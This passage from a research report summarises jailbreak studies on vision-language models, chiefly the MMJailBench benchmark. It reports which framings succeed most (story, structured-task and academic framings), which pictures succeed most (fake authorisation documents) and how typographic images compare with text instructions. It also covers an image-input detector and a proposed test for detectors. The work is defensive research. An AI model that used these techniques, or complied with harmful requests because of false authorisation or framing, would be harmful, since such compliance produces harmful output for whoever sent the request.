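With this arrangement, refusals of benign prompts returned to within a point of their text-only level. Programming attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 10% of the time, the same rate as when every input had a picture. Logic attacks succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 13% when every input had a picture. The low false-positive rate applies only to plain questions, and the study doesn't report how often the detector flags students' real programming exercises.

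### Changing one thing at a time

Most image attacks change the wording, the picture and the placement of the instruction together, so a result on one attack doesn't show which change mattered. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the three separately. It combines 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing them, five kinds of picture and two placements of the instruction (as text or as writing in an image), which makes 16,320 prompts. It measures how often 16 vision-language models comply with these prompts and does not test any detector.

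Framing had the largest effect, with a gap of more than 40 points between the most and least successful framings. Stories, structured tasks and academic analysis were the most successful. Pictures had a smaller effect, which depended on what they showed.

| Picture beside the request | Attack success rate | Change from no picture (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation document | 47.7% | +13.0 |
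| Identity credential | 45.2% | +10.5 |
| Scene of the task | 44.9% | +10.1 |
| Professional role | 43.6% | +8.8 |
| Dangerous context | 43.2% | +8.5 |
| Blank | 37.0% | +2.2 |
| Random noise | 35.5% | +0.8 |
| Nature | 35.5% | +0.7 |

The authorisation document is a coherent attack in visual form. Like the museum conservator's written claim, it gives a false reason for the request, and it raised the success rate more than a picture of the danger itself did. A blank picture had only a small effect, whereas Wei and colleagues found that adding one raised attack success on HADES by about 28% for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B.

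On average, attacks succeeded less often when the instruction was written in the picture (40.6%) than when it was given as text (50.7%). Models sometimes misread the picture, which explains part of the gap, but it was still 8.5 points after Wang, Wang and colleagues excluded those cases. Older models could be far more vulnerable to typographic images than to text. In tests by Broomfield and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash complied with 3% of harmful requests given as text and 72% given as a single typographic image. The effect still varies by model, and for three of the 16 models in MMJailBench, the choice between text and image changed the success rate by more than 34 points.

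The same design could test what an image detector responds to. MMJailBench contains only harmful requests, so researchers would run the detector on every combination and add 272 harmless requests in the same framings, pictures and carriers. A detector that responds to typographic images would flag the harmless requests whenever they appeared as writing in a picture. One that treats official-looking documents as a sign of safety would miss more harmful requests beside an authorisation document than beside a blank page.
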